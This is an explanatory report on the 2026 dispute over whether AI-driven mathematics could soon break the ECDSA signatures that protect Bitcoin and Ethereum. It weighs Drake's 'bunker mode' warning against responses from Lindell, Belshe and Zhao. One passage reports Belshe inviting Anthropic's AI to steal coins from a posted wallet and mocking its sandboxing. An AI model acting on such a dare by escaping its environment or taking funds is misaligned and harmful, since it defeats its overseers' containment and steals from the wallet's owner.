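# Industry pushback against the claim that AI will soon break Bitcoin and Ethereum signatures

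## What did Justin Drake warn about, and how do these signatures work?

Bitcoin and Ethereum are the two largest cryptocurrencies. Each keeps its record of payments, the blockchain, on thousands of computers, and no bank checks who is paying whom. A holder authorises a payment with a digital signature, which is a pair of numbers that only someone with a certain secret can produce and that anyone can check. On 7 October 2026 Justin Drake, a researcher at the Ethereum Foundation (the non-profit that supports Ethereum's development), wrote on the social network X that mathematics done by AI might make those signatures forgeable, perhaps before quantum computers do. Four people in the industry rejected the warning or played it down, on different grounds: Yehuda Lindell, head of cryptography at the exchange Coinbase; Mike Belshe of the custody firm BitGo; Haseeb Qureshi of the investment firm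 Dragonfly; and Changpeng Zhao of the exchange Binance.

### Keys, signatures and addresses

Each holder starts with a private key, a whole number that wallet software picks at random from about 10^77 possibilities. Whoever knows the number can spend the coins, and nobody can reset it.

The software computes a public key from the private key, and other people use the public key to check the holder's signatures without learning the private key. Bitcoin and Ethereum both do this on an elliptic curve named secp256k1. The curve is the set of points (x, y) that satisfy y² = x³ + 7, except that the arithmetic wraps around at a very large prime number, as hours wrap around at twelve. A fixed rule adds any two points on the curve to give a third. Everyone starts from the same agreed point, G. If the private key is d, the public key is the point Q = dG, the sum of d copies of G.

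Computing Q from d takes about 256 doublings and at most as many additions, rather than 10^77 additions. Doubling G gives 2G, doubling again gives 4G, then 8G, and adding the right results together gives dG for any d in the range. A phone can do this in well under a second. Recovering d from Q is the elliptic-curve discrete logarithm problem, and nobody has published a comparable shortcut for ordinary computers. The best published methods need around 2^128 steps on this curve, a number with 39 digits.

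The elliptic curve digital signature algorithm, ECDSA, uses the pair of keys to authorise payments. The software condenses the transaction into a number z. It draws another random number k, for this signature only, computes the point kG and keeps r, the x-coordinate of that point. Then it computes s = (z + rd)/k, again in wrap-around arithmetic, and publishes r and s as the signature. A checker, who knows Q but not d or k, computes the point (z/s)G + (r/s)Q. Because Q is dG, that sum equals ((z + rd)/s)G, which is kG, so its x-coordinate must equal r. If someone alters the amount or the recipient, z changes and the match fails. Without d, there is no known practical way to find an s that fits.

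A hash function scrambles an input of any length into a short string of fixed length. The same input always gives the same output, and nobody knows a practical way to recover the input from the output of the hash functions used here. A typical Bitcoin address is a hash of the public key, and Ethereum derives its addresses with a hash function named Keccak-256, as Project Eleven's *quantum attack vectors in ethereum* explains. People can therefore receive money at an address without revealing the public key. The network needs that key to check a signature, so the first payment out of an address permanently reveals it on the blockchain. Some types of Bitcoin address show the public key from the start.

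Stone (2026), in *Could AI Crack Bitcoin's Locks?*, notes that people often confuse Bitcoin's two protections, the hash function SHA-256 and the signature scheme ECDSA. Miners use SHA-256 to build blocks, and it also hides the public keys behind addresses. Breaking it would not give a thief anyone's private key, but breaking ECDSA would let a thief take the coins at any address with an exposed public key. Such addresses hold about 31% of all bitcoin, by a count Stone cites. If an address has never sent a transaction and its public key is still hidden, the thief would have to get past the hash before attacking ECDSA.

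Quantum computers are the familiar threat to this arrangement, but they would weaken one part much more than the other. Shor's algorithm, a 1994 procedure for quantum computers, solves the discrete logarithm problem efficiently. Against a hash, a quantum computer only reduces the number of guesses to its square root, which according to Project Eleven leaves hashes of the current size safe. The industry uses "Q-day" to mean the day when somebody has a large enough quantum computer. In March 2026, Google Quantum AI estimated that fewer than 500,000 physical qubits, the basic units of such a machine, might break Bitcoin's curve in minutes. Stone adds that this is still far beyond any existing machine. Drake warned in October about a break that needs no quantum computer.

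### An assumption without a proof

Nobody has published an efficient way for ordinary computers to solve the elliptic-curve discrete logarithm problem, but that doesn't prove that none exists. ECDSA therefore rests on what cryptographers call a hardness assumption, an unproven belief that a given mathematical problem can't be solved efficiently.

No one has proved that no efficient method exists, and such a proof would be hard to find because it would also show that P differs from NP. That would settle the best-known open question in computer science, which is whether a computer can quickly solve every problem whose solutions it can quickly check. Hash functions have no such proof either. Cryptographers rely instead on the fact that attempts to find an efficient method have failed. Neal Koblitz and Victor Miller independently proposed elliptic-curve cryptography in 1985, and four decades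 of searching by people with strong incentives to succeed have produced no practical attack by an ordinary computer on a well-chosen curve of this size.

That record is strong evidence about what human mathematicians can find, but it is much less clear how far the evidence applies to machines that do mathematics in bulk. Most of the dispute over Drake's post is about this question.

### What Drake wrote

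Drake works on Ethereum's scaling and consensus and, more recently, on its defences against quantum computers. In January he announced a post-quantum team at the Ethereum Foundation. *Cryptographers Urgently Debating Whether AI Could Break Bitcoin's Security 'in Months'* (Torpey, 2026) quotes his October post, where he wrote that, in his opinion, it was "now reasonable to brace for the possibility that ECDSA breaks before qday", and put the timing as "in the worst case in months not years". By a break he meant "fast private key recovery", for example within a week, on existing hardware, such as a large cluster of graphics processors (GPUs, the chips that also train AI models).

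This is a demanding definition. When Drake restated his case in early December, he put the security of today's curves at roughly 128 bits, the 2^128 steps mentioned above, according to EconoTimes' *Ethereum Researcher Justin Drake Says AI Could Weaken Cryptography Within Months*. He thought a nation state might manage an attack at 80 bits, and a large GPU cluster could manage one at about 60. To get from 128 bits to 60, a new method would have to cut the work by a factor of 2^68, or about 300 billion billion. An advance that lowered security to, say, 110 bits could be the greatest on the problem in forty years and still be far from a break in Drake's sense. The opposite worry is that mathematical progress need not come in small steps, and a new kind of method could close the whole gap at once.

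The week in the definition also matters because an attacker who needs that long for each key can empty addresses whose public keys have been visible for years, but cannot intercept an ordinary payment, which the network normally confirms much sooner. Drake's advice to holders makes sense only against the slower kind of attack.

Drake's warning named ECDSA in particular. Torpey points out that Bitcoin's newer Taproot outputs use Schnorr signatures instead. But Schnorr signatures on the same curve depend on the same discrete logarithm problem, so a fast way to recover private keys would break them too.

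Drake also thinks elliptic curves are easier to break than hash functions. EconoTimes reports that in December he singled out "algebraic cryptography", a family that includes elliptic curves, as particularly vulnerable to advances in AI. The rule for adding points on a curve makes public keys quick to compute, but it also has a rich mathematical structure about which people keep proving new theorems. Designers of hash functions try to leave no such structure to exploit. Shor's algorithm lends Drake's ranking some support, since it breaks elliptic curves efficiently and has no equally powerful counterpart against hash functions. Lindell disputes the ranking on historical grounds. Even if Drake is right that curves would fail sooner, it doesn't follow that they will fail by any particular date.

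### Bunker mode

Based on this ranking, Drake called on the industry to "calmly begin planning" for "bunker mode," a controlled mass migration of funds to fresh addresses, where a hash hides the public key from attackers. He wanted large holders to go first, and Torpey lists Binance, the brokerage Robinhood and the stablecoin issuer Tether among those he had in mind. Under the plan, anyone who later has to sign a transaction from a fresh address should send the remaining funds to another fresh address. Wise (2026), in *Initiate 'bunker mode' to protect crypto from AI, says Justin Drake*, adds that this transfer should ideally happen in the same block of transactions as the payment.

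Drake told holders not to hurry, saying a rushed migration would do more harm than good. He also said that leaving bunker mode safely would require "post-AI cryptography", meaning signatures that withstand both AI-driven mathematics and quantum computers. He said he would push to speed up Ethereum's work on these signatures.

Many Bitcoin users found the drama odd because Satoshi Nakamoto, Bitcoin's pseudonymous inventor, recommended in 2008 using a new pair of keys for every transaction to protect privacy, and careful holders have done so ever since. Following the same instruction on Ethereum requires a real change of behaviour, because a user normally keeps one account and uses it to send and receive for years. Wise also reports Drake's remark that Nakamoto's large and very visible holdings might draw the first attacks and so shield smaller investors for a while.

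### The release that prompted the post

The day before Drake's post, OpenAI published a large collection of mathematics papers. Its announcement, *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, described "a broad range of new mathematical results" from an internal model that it had not yet released. OpenAI put the papers in a public repository, along with versions of many of the proofs in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check each step. It also published ten summaries of the model's reasoning and some statistics on the problems attempted. The average result took about as much computing power as three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro, OpenAI's premium service. The announcement does not mention cryptography.

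Chen (2026), in *OpenAI Releases 722 AI Math Manuscripts, Warns of Errors*, counted 722 manuscripts, which OpenAI had grouped into 372 families of results, so the "722 results" in Drake's post are manuscripts. According to Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026), in *On mass-produced math*, OpenAI had given the model about 4,000 open problems. OpenAI counted 63% of the 372 families as fully solved and another 27% as solved in special cases, and 42% had complete Lean proofs. By 10 October OpenAI had withdrawn three proofs and repaired fourteen, which Leech and colleagues consider normal for work at the frontier.

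The OpenAI release shook mathematicians. The Straits Times' *‘Breathtaking’, ‘devastating’: Mathematics reels after new OpenAI release* (2026) quotes one who said that a human with such a result would instantly get a Fields Medal, the highest honour for mathematicians under forty. But the release did not settle any of the Millennium Prize Problems, including P versus NP.

This has very little to do with signatures directly. *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026), a selection from the repository on the computer scientist Lance Fortnow's website, lists forty families of results in theoretical computer science, and none of their titles concerns the discrete logarithm problem on elliptic curves. Drake cited one of the results, a way of multiplying two very long whole numbers in fewer than n log n steps, where n is the number of digits. Arnold Schönhage and Volker Strassen conjectured in 1971 that n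 log n was the best possible, and David Harvey and Joris van der Hoeven achieved it in 2019. Many specialists considered the matter settled.

The multiplication result bears on Drake's case only by analogy, since multiplying enormous numbers faster does not help recover a 256-bit private key. Experts had believed for half a century that no better method existed, in a part of mathematics close to everyday arithmetic, and a machine found one. ECDSA rests on a similar belief. The analogy is fair, but breaking ECDSA would require a far larger improvement. A small speedup to an already very fast method is little evidence of whether 2^128 steps can be reduced to 2^60.

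The weakest part of Drake's post is his further argument that someone was holding results back, which he inferred from how little cryptography there was in this release and similar ones. He wrote that he had seen the US government censor academic work on quantum attacks firsthand, and that "backroom interventionism" was his base case. His experience counts for something, but there are more ordinary explanations. The model produced no publishable result on roughly nine in ten of the problems it tried, so attacks on elliptic curves may be among the failures, or OpenAI may never have set the problem. Drake's argument is also very hard to test from outside, because it treats finding fewer results as a reason for more alarm.

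### Who took him seriously

Ethereum co-founder Vitalik Buterin replied the same day. He accepted Drake's premise that people should take the risk from AI-accelerated mathematics seriously, but he did not, for now, endorse the most visible part of Drake's remedy. He did not recommend a scramble to move funds to new wallets, because he had lost more to botched migrations than to hacks. He wrote that the industry should reduce its exposure to "potentially AI-vulnerable cryptography" as well as to the quantum-vulnerable kind. His doubts extend to lattices, the mathematical objects behind some quantum-resistant signatures. In September Buterin had bet against an AI-driven crash of Bitcoin, which is consistent with his reply, since a person can think an event unlikely and still want protection against it.

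Stone, citing a report by the news site The Block, writes that Matthew Green, a professor of cryptography at Johns Hopkins University, shared Drake's concerns. Green's support carries weight because he is an academic cryptographer with no role at the Ethereum Foundation, but it doesn't mean he endorsed a timetable of months. Other cryptographers disagreed with Drake, including Lindell and Adam Back, who runs the Bitcoin company Blockstream and dismissed the post in a single mocking word.

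### Possible, or likely?

In that sentence, Drake called it reasonable to brace for a possibility, gave "months" as the worst case, and assigned no probability. Press coverage dropped these qualifications to varying degrees. Edison kept "could" in the headline of *AI Could Break Bitcoin in Months. Cryptographers Are Taking the Threat Seriously* but left out that months was the worst case. Wise went much further, reporting that Drake had predicted that AI "will" break elliptic curve cryptography within months and that he considered the breakthrough essentially inevitable. Drake's published words do not support either claim.

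Showing that a break within months is improbable answers the prediction in Wise's article. Drake's own wording is harder to rebut, because a critic has to show that the chance is too small, or the precautions too costly, for holders to start preparing now. If a custodian holds $10 billion at addresses with exposed public keys and thinks there is a 1% chance of a break next year, its expected loss is up to $100 million. A careful migration might well be worth its cost even though a break is unlikely.

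## Why did Coinbase's head of cryptography call the warning "the very definition of FUD"?

Yehuda Lindell answered Drake on X on 8 October, one day after the warning. He called it "a really bad take" and wrote that he was commenting only because it had spread widely. Lindell, who runs cryptography at Coinbase, is also a professor of computer science at Bar-Ilan University in Israel and a fellow of the International Association for Cryptologic Research, the field's main scholarly society. He co-wrote the textbook *Introduction to Modern Cryptography* with Jonathan Katz. According to Torpey, Lindell also received the RSA Conference's 2026 award for mathematics.

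Much of Lindell's research is on how several parties can jointly produce something, such as an ECDSA signature, without any of them holding the whole private key. He therefore knows the signature scheme very well, though attacking the curves underneath it is a separate speciality. Both he and Drake also have an interest in the dispute, which doesn't settle who is right. Lindell works for a company that would suffer if the warning scared its customers, and Drake works on the defences that the warning would speed up.

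Lindell, Coinbase's head of cryptography, objected that Drake had raised an alarm without evidence, which is a weaker claim than saying a break is impossible. FUD, short for "fear, uncertainty and doubt", is the crypto industry's word for alarm spread without good grounds. Torpey put "the very definition of FUD" in his subheading and attributed it to Lindell, who also used the words "fear mongering" in the thread.

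### Lindell's argument and his allies

Lindell says cryptographers have relied on the hardness of elliptic curves for decades and that, to his understanding, there is "no evidence whatsoever pointing to a break". Drake's warning drew on OpenAI's mathematics release, but Lindell argues that a model that proves theorems has not shown that any problem assumed to be hard is actually easy. He says the inference from AI's "amazing math" to a danger for elliptic curves "has no logical basis whatsoever".

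Lucien Bourdon, an analyst at Trezor, which makes small devices for storing private keys offline, made a similar argument more cautiously. Stone, citing a report by The Block from 8 October, writes that Bourdon saw no credible published research undermining the mathematics of ECDSA. That doesn't rule out work that nobody outside a laboratory or an intelligence agency has seen. Bourdon also warned that a mass migration would help phishers, according to FintecDaily's *加密货币要进「掩体模式」？* (2026), a Chinese-language explainer. The alarm creates this risk whatever the odds of a break, because someone who believes that an old address has become unsafe and that the coins must move today is easier to trick with a fake wallet app.

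Rob Hamilton, who runs the bitcoin custody and insurance firm AnchorWatch and is not a cryptographer, made the objection specific enough to answer. He wrote that "math may break" was strictly hypothetical, though he wouldn't call it impossible, and that he was looking for "meaningful progress on math related to ECDSA". He later asked which open problems, other than the discrete logarithm problem and P versus NP, would break ECDSA if solved. That is a good question, and the faster multiplication Drake had cited doesn't answer it.

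Lindell also wrote that a general break of public-key cryptography would let criminals forge the certificates that identify bank websites, or pass off malware as a signed banking app or a whole operating system. He called raising that prospect "fear mongering since there's zero evidence to this capability existing". However, the breadth of the damage doesn't make a break any less likely. Coin holders would also have less recourse than bank customers, because a bank can replace a certificate and often reverse a fraudulent transfer, while nobody can reverse a theft of bitcoin.

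Drake considers hash functions safer than elliptic curves. Lindell's last point was that "historically hash functions have been more broken than elliptic curves". He is right about the history. Xiaoyun Wang and her colleagues broke the widely used hash function MD5 in 2004, and a team from Google and the Dutch institute CWI broke its successor SHA-1 in 2017, while well-chosen elliptic curves remained unbroken over the same period. But those teams found collisions, meaning two different inputs with the same output. The security of a fresh address depends instead on nobody being able to work back from the hash to the hidden public key. Nobody has published a practical way to do that even for MD5, which dates from 1991. The history is therefore weaker evidence against Drake's ranking than Lindell suggests, although it is a good reason not to treat any hash function as unbreakable.

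### What forty years without an attack can show

A failed search for an attack is good evidence that none exists if the searchers would probably have found one and reported it. Academic cryptographers fit this description fairly well, since a fast attack on elliptic curves would make the career of whoever published it. Thieves would not publish an attack, but they could have used it to empty some of the richest addresses on the blockchain, and Stone reports that no AI or quantum computer has broken Bitcoin's signatures. Intelligence agencies are the obvious exception, because they would neither publish an attack nor use it to steal coins.

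The strength of this evidence depends on how hard the method would be for people to find. Suppose, purely for illustration, that in 1985 there was a 10% chance that a fast method existed. If forty years of human effort had a 95% chance of finding it, the failure to do so lowers the 10% to about half a percent. If the method is so strange that people had only a 5% chance of finding it in that time, the same failure lowers the 10% only to about 9.5%. Drake was worried about methods of the second kind, which only a machine would find, and Lindell's record is very weak evidence against those.

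Hamilton's request for visible progress first has a similar limit. Some cryptography weakens in stages. Researchers reported flaws in MD5 in the 1990s, years before Wang's collisions, so users who followed the research had time to switch. Other schemes have failed suddenly. SIKE, a scheme for exchanging secret keys, was built on maps between elliptic curves and designed to resist quantum computers. Its basic design dated from 2011, and in July 2022 the American standards agency NIST picked it for further study as a possible standard. Within weeks, Wouter Castryck and Thomas Decru published an attack that recovered its keys in about an hour on one processor core, using a 1997 theorem that cryptographers had overlooked.

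SIKE relied on a different problem from ECDSA and gave attackers extra information that Bitcoin's signatures do not, so the attack on SIKE did not carry over to ECDSA. Researchers had also studied SIKE for eleven years, compared with forty for ordinary elliptic curves. Still, a month before the attack, a cryptographer could truthfully have said there was no evidence of a break.

When Lindell wrote, outsiders knew little about whether the AI companies had tried their best models on elliptic curves, or what had happened if they had. The lack of a published result was therefore weak evidence that the models could not produce one.

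News reports in December gave this point some support. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Identified, OpenAI Reproduced Elliptic-Curve Weakness* (2026) dates Anthropic's discovery of a reported weakness in elliptic-curve cryptography to October, the month of Lindell's thread. Stone's *AI Elliptic Curve Weakness* (2026) stresses that no laboratory or agency has said the weakness affects Bitcoin's curve. Lindell could not have known about unpublished work, and "to my understanding" was an honest qualification, but some of the evidence was not public for part of that autumn.

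### Hard to prove and hard to compute

Alexander Wissner-Gross, a co-host of the technology podcast *Moonshots*, put the inference that Lindell objects to most simply on 15 October. In an episode that Stone quotes, he said that "Crypto depends on math being hard" and that AI is starting to make hard mathematics solvable. The word "hard" has two meanings here. A theorem is hard when people struggle to find a proof, though a good enough mathematician, human or machine, may find one, whereas the discrete logarithm problem is hard because every published method takes too many steps. Mathematical talent can't produce a faster method if none exists.

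Lindell is right that success with theorems does not show that elliptic curves are weak. But "no logical basis whatsoever" goes too far, because finding a faster way to break them is also a mathematical problem. The chance of a break next year is roughly the chance that a fast method exists, multiplied by the chance that someone finds it within the year if it does. AI that is better at mathematics raises the second chance without changing the first. As a hypothetical example, if there is a 5% chance that a method exists, and AI raises the yearly chance of finding it from 0.1% to 10%, then the progress Lindell dismisses would raise the overall risk a hundredfold, from 0.005% to 0.5%, though the risk would still be low.

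### The hardness assumptions that fell in October

By then, AI had done more than prove theorems. *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP*, a paper by Josh Alman and Virginia Vassilevska Williams dated 5 October, refuted two standard hardness assumptions in theoretical computer science. An internal Anthropic model had produced the proof, which the two researchers simplified and strengthened.

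The 3SUM problem is to determine whether a list of n numbers contains three that add up to zero. Simple methods take about n² steps, and computer scientists had assumed since the 1990s that no method could get the exponent below 2 by any fixed amount. The new method lowers it to 1.9992. The all-pairs shortest paths problem, or APSP, is to find the shortest route between every two points in a network of n points. Its exponent falls from 3 to 2.9995.

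In practice these savings are tiny. For a list of a trillion numbers, going from n² to n^1.9992 cuts the work by about 2%, before counting any overhead in the new method. Halving the work would take a list of more than 10^376 entries, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. Cutting the security of Bitcoin's curve by the same proportion as the exponent would take it from 128 bits to about 127.95, while Drake's definition of a break requires a drop to around 60 bits.

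The refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis was a bigger upset. The hypothesis concerns 3-SAT, a logic puzzle with n true-or-false variables and a list of conditions that each involve three of them. The puzzle is to find values that satisfy every condition. Trying every combination takes 2^n attempts, and the hypothesis held that even the best method needs time that grows exponentially with n. OpenAI released a refutation by one of its models on 26 October, more than two weeks after Lindell's thread, and Anthropic posted its own. The computer scientist Lance Fortnow reported in *The Exponential Time Refutation* that OpenAI's proof came with a version checked in Lean, and that other researchers posted simpler proofs within days.

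A method that takes less than exponential time can still be too slow to be practical. One that took 2^(n/log n) steps would be enough to refute the hypothesis, yet with a thousand variables it would need about 2^100 steps. The refutation also leaves P versus NP open. Methods for factoring large numbers in less than exponential time have existed for decades, and RSA, which relies on factoring, is still in use because its users chose keys of 2,048 bits or more. Website operators can lengthen an RSA key by changing a setting, but Bitcoin's users would have to agree on an upgrade to the whole network and then move their coins.

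ECDSA does not depend on any of these assumptions. Nobody ever derived the hardness of the discrete logarithm problem from 3SUM, shortest paths or the Exponential Time Hypothesis, so disproving them did not weaken any argument that signatures are safe. Hamilton had made a similar point about AI's recent breakthroughs, describing them as answers to defined questions rather than a general crack in hardness assumptions.

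The refutations do weaken the argument from experts' confidence. Lindell spoke of "decades old hardness assumptions like elliptic curve cryptography", as though their age were reassuring. Three days before he wrote, a machine had overturned an assumption that specialists had held since the 1990s, and another of about the same age was overturned later that month. Like the faster multiplication, these results are much closer to the situation Drake fears than a new proof in topology would be.

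It seems reasonable to trust the phrase "experts have long believed" less after these results, but they don't seem to give any particular reason to expect that elliptic curves are next. People hear about the assumptions that were refuted and seldom about those that models attacked without success. Humans had also probably searched more thoroughly for a fast attack on elliptic curves, which has been worth billions of dollars for years, whereas a slightly faster algorithm for 3SUM wouldn't have made anyone rich. And the gains on 3SUM and shortest paths were about as small as a refutation can be.

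### The Anthropic post that people took for an attack

Between those two refutations, Anthropic published *Claude reveals ECDSA curve origins* (2026). The post, dated 16 October, solved a historical puzzle about a family of curves that NIST issued in 2000. On the 21 October episode of *Moonshots*, Wissner-Gross said the post showed that "frontier models can probably achieve astonishing inversion attacks against crypto systems". Stone compares that remark with the post's statement that the result is "not a cryptographic break, new attack, or weakness in the ECDSA curves". Anthropic also told readers that no action was needed.

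It was unclear where the NIST curves had come from. *Cloud of suspicion lifted from NIST curves* (Cook, 2026) gives their equation as y² = x³ − 3x + b, with the same wrap-around arithmetic as Bitcoin's curve. The number b came from hashing a "seed", and the US National Security Agency (NSA) had supplied the seeds without explanation. Cryptographers wondered whether the agency had tried many seeds until it found a curve that it secretly knew how to break. They had some reason to, because the NSA planted a backdoor in a random number generator called Dual_EC_DRBG. Jerry Solinas, the NSA mathematician behind the seeds, recalled making them by hashing a joke sentence, something like "Give Bob and Jerry a raise", but nobody could reproduce the exact sentence.

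His memory was wrong. The cryptography engineer Filippo Valsorda (2026), in *The NIST Elliptic Curves Seeds Bounty Has Been Claimed*, explains that the seeds came from drand48, an ordinary random number generator available to programmers at the time, initialized from the computer's clock. A clock time of 01:52:34 UTC on 16 August 1997 leads to the curve P-256 on the 1,842nd try. Valsorda, who had offered the bounty three years earlier, wrote his own program to check the claim before accepting it.

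Claude did recover a hidden input from a published output, which may be why the word "inversion" came to mind. But the input was a time within a span of about two years, or 63 million seconds, and a computer can try them all once someone has guessed the right generator. A private key, by contrast, has about 10^77 possible values. Cook says in a footnote that the work took a lot of brute force, with some cleverness in choosing what to try, and does not imply that language models are necessarily a threat to encryption. He mentions speculation that AI laboratories are looking for weaknesses in cryptography itself, and calls that "a different matter than searching for seeds".

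The post doesn't concern Bitcoin or Ethereum, because both use secp256k1, which is not one of the NIST curves. FintecDaily points out that secp256k1's parameters never involved a mysterious seed.

If anything, the result made the NIST curves look safer. In 2017 Daniel Bernstein and Tanja Lange described how someone with 70 bits of freedom in choosing a seed, or about 2^70 options, could have aimed for a hypothetical class of weak curves. Valsorda calculates that the NSA would have had barely 30 bits, too few for the technique to work, even if it could pick any second in 1997 or 1998 and any of the first sixteen suitable curves that followed. About half of the valid seeds never appeared in the standard, and nobody has found a good reason why, but his calculation already allows for this.

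Neal Koblitz and Alfred Menezes had argued in 2015 that the NSA could hardly have exploited a weakness that more than fifteen years of public research had missed. Lindell's argument is the same, and in the NSA's case it held up. His version is harder to defend, however, because he was judging what machines might discover next rather than what one agency could have known in 1997.

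## What did Mike Belshe and Changpeng Zhao deny, and what did they concede?

Lindell said that nobody had evidence of a break. Mike Belshe and Changpeng Zhao, who each founded or co-founded a company that holds other people's coins, went further and said AI would not break Bitcoin's cryptography. But Belshe agreed that wallets need protection from quantum computers now, and Zhao accepted that AI makes it easier to steal coins in other ways.

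### Belshe's denial

Belshe, the chief executive of BitGo, which stores cryptocurrency for institutions, responded to the warning on 8 October, the same day as Lindell. According to Singh (2026), in *BitGo CEO Mike Belshe Rejects Claim That AI Can Break Bitcoin*, he rejected the idea that AI will break Bitcoin's cryptography but agreed that holders should protect their wallets now against quantum computers. Belshe does not specialize in breaking codes, though he is an engineer who helped design the protocol behind the web's HTTP/2 standard while at Google.

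Belshe had been sceptical of AI companies for some time. In early August he published the address of a BitGo wallet holding 100 bitcoin, worth about $6.3 million according to Haberler's *BitGo CEO'su Anthropic'e meydan okudu* (2026), and invited Anthropic to take the coins. He added that Anthropic was bad at building the sealed environments in which its models run, very good at advertising them, or both, according to InternetUA's *Найпотужнішому ШІ запропонували зламати біткоїн-гаманець* (2026).

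The dare is weak evidence about Drake's warning. Anthropic had little to gain by accepting it, and a thief who could recover private keys would probably start with larger holdings. Belshe was also mocking claims about what AI agents can do on a computer network, which takes different skills from finding new mathematics, and he did so two months before OpenAI released its papers.

Belshe has also been sceptical about quantum computers, at least about the dates. Earlier in 2026 Project Eleven, which works on post-quantum security, warned that quantum computers could seriously threaten Bitcoin by 2030 and would more likely than not break current encryption by 2033. Live Bitcoin News reports that Belshe rejected the warning and questioned the motives behind it. But BitGo's *Mike Belshe and Dylan LeClair on Bitcoin's Cycle, Quantum, and Public Markets* (2026), a panel recording from July, covers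 why the industry should add quantum resistance quickly and "take that risk off the table". Someone can consistently think 2030 is too early and still want the work done well ahead of time.

### Preparing for one attack and dismissing the other

It is also consistent for a custodian to spend money preparing for a quantum attack while dismissing a mathematical one. The method for a quantum attack has been known since 1994, and although the machine it needs doesn't exist yet, engineers can count qubits and estimate how far away it is. A mathematical attack would run on ordinary computers, but it needs a method that is still unknown and may not exist.

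However, Belshe's precaution works in much the same way whether the first attack comes from AI or quantum computers. BitGo has released tools that help institutions find and reduce their exposure to quantum computers. In the announcement, quoted by The Block, Belshe said that "the safest key is one whose public key has never been revealed onchain". Drake's bunker mode rests on the same principle. BitGo's wallets already use new addresses for Bitcoin transactions, according to CFOtech. A client who follows BitGo's advice because of quantum computers therefore also gets much of whatever protection bunker mode offers against AI. For Bitcoin, at least, Belshe and Drake disagree more about why and how urgently to hide public keys than about whether to hide them.

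BitGo's tools work at the wallet level and leave Bitcoin itself unchanged, so they can't provide the new signatures that a lasting fix would need. According to Bitcoin Magazine, they also don't cover coins in address types that show the public key from the start, such as Taproot. The magazine cites an estimate that 6.9 million bitcoin have exposed public keys, while Stone cites a count of 6.26 million.

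In the same announcement, Belshe spoke of "the proven security of multi-signature", meaning wallets that require signatures from several private keys, often two out of three. These wallets protect very well against a thief who steals one key, because the thief still needs another from a different person or place. They would do little against a fast mathematical break, because an attacker who could recover one private key in a week could recover a second in another week, or both in the same week with twice the hardware.

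Belshe's flat denial about AI looks less cautious than the rest of his position. He doubted Project Eleven's quantum dates but was still willing to pay to remove the risk. Drake asked for much the same attitude towards AI when he told people to brace for a possibility. To accept that reasoning for quantum computing but reject it for AI, Belshe would need to show that the AI risk is far smaller or that preparing for it costs far more. The AI risk may well be far smaller. The cost argument is harder to make for a Bitcoin custodian that already uses new addresses, though it is easier to make for Ethereum.

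### Zhao's posts

Zhao founded Binance, the largest cryptocurrency exchange, and stepped down as its chief executive in 2023. He made his remarks in two X posts around 23 October, about two weeks after Drake's. Francis (2026), in *Bitcoin News*, summarises him as saying that AI won't break Bitcoin's cryptography but that leaked data fuels phishing, in which a criminal poses as someone the victim trusts. A customer's name, phone number and account history make a phishing message much more convincing, and criminals can use AI to write thousands of them.

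Zhao also warned people not to assume that any wallet is completely secure. Ishtiaque (2026) summarizes this warning as "No Crypto Wallet Is 100% Safe" in the headline of *Binance Founder CZ Makes Shocking Claim About AI Hacking*. In the same posts, Zhao argued that people who worry about AI attacking cryptocurrency overlook the risks to the internet and the ordinary financial system. The Chinese news article *AI“杀死币圈”？* (凤凰网, 2026) reports that he called cryptocurrency safer than banks or the internet.

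Zhao seems to have been giving a general view of AI and crypto rather than answering Drake, although he had a reason to respond because Drake had named Binance among the companies that should move their funds first. In the post that Ishtiaque quotes, Zhao wrote of "everyone worried about AI". He had expressed a similar view in June, months before Drake's warning, when he told Galaxy Research that AI might threaten humanity's existence but not crypto, according to MEXC's *CZ argues AI agents will bring crypto-powered finance to billions worldwide* (2026).

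### The Binance theft

On 29 October, less than a week after Zhao's posts, thieves took about $6.3 billion from a Binance hot wallet, which is kept online so that the exchange can pay customers quickly. It was the largest known theft of cryptocurrency. Binance's investigators found that an employee had downloaded malicious code onto his work computer during a job interview with a fake company (Ingham, 2026, *Crypto industry hit by three or four hacks a day*). The FBI blamed TraderTraitor, a hacking group linked to the North Korean government. North Korea denied involvement.

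Zhao admitted at the Oxford Union debating society on 3 November that employees had not followed "some basic internal security procedures". He said the attackers had used AI to analyse Binance's systems "very quickly" once they were inside. According to FintecDaily's *就在前天，赵长鹏在牛津，回答了 19 个问题* (2026), he estimated that they had spent five or six months preparing, and he declined to promise that Binance would never lose money this way again. Binance said it would cover its customers' losses, and by then about $2.85 billion of the stolen assets had been frozen or intercepted.

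凤凰网 treated the theft as a humiliation for Zhao. The theft does make his boast about banks look foolish, but it fits the rest of what he had said, because the thieves deceived an employee and exploited weak internal controls. Nothing in Binance's account suggests they broke a signature.

VnExpress' *Nhà sáng lập Binance cảnh báo 'ngân hàng dễ bị hack hơn* (2026) reports that Zhao still considered banks easier to hack than crypto exchanges. He said at Oxford that many banks were being hacked without telling anyone, whereas anybody can watch a theft on a blockchain. Banks do sometimes keep quiet, but this argument has the same flaw as Drake's suspicion that somebody was suppressing cryptographic results, because both men treat silence as evidence of what they already believe.

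Zhao became more explicit about AI's part in ordinary hacking. "AI is just making hacking so much easier now," he told Yahoo Finance, in an interview that 24/7 Wall St.'s *Binance's $6.3 Billion Hack* (2026) quotes. On 30 November he said that in a typical breach, attackers use one developer's computer to reach the systems that build and deploy software, then use AI to search that software for weak points. EconoTimes' *Zhao Urges Outbound Monitoring as AI Speeds Vulnerability Searches* also reports his estimate that watching and filtering outgoing network traffic could stop 70% to 90% of attacks by Trojans, programs that hide malicious code. At Oxford he had also said that AI might lead the industry to update its cryptographic algorithms. That brought him slightly closer to Drake's position, and in December he went further and called for deadlines.

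### How thieves have taken coins so far

The largest recent thefts had little to do with the mathematics of signatures. The accounts of the Bitget and Liquid thefts come from 凤凰网.

| Theft | Amount | How the thieves got in |
|---|---|---|
| Binance, October 2026 | $6.3 billion | Malicious code from a fake job interview |
| Bybit, February 2025 | $1.5 billion | A doctored web page on which staff approved a transfer |
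| Bitget, 2026 | $388 million | An unknown flaw in another firm's security product, then forged withdrawal orders |
| Liquid Network, 2026 | $319 million | A software flaw in code that had missed the usual formal audit |

At Bitget the private keys never leaked. The thieves didn't need them, because they persuaded the exchange's own system to sign.

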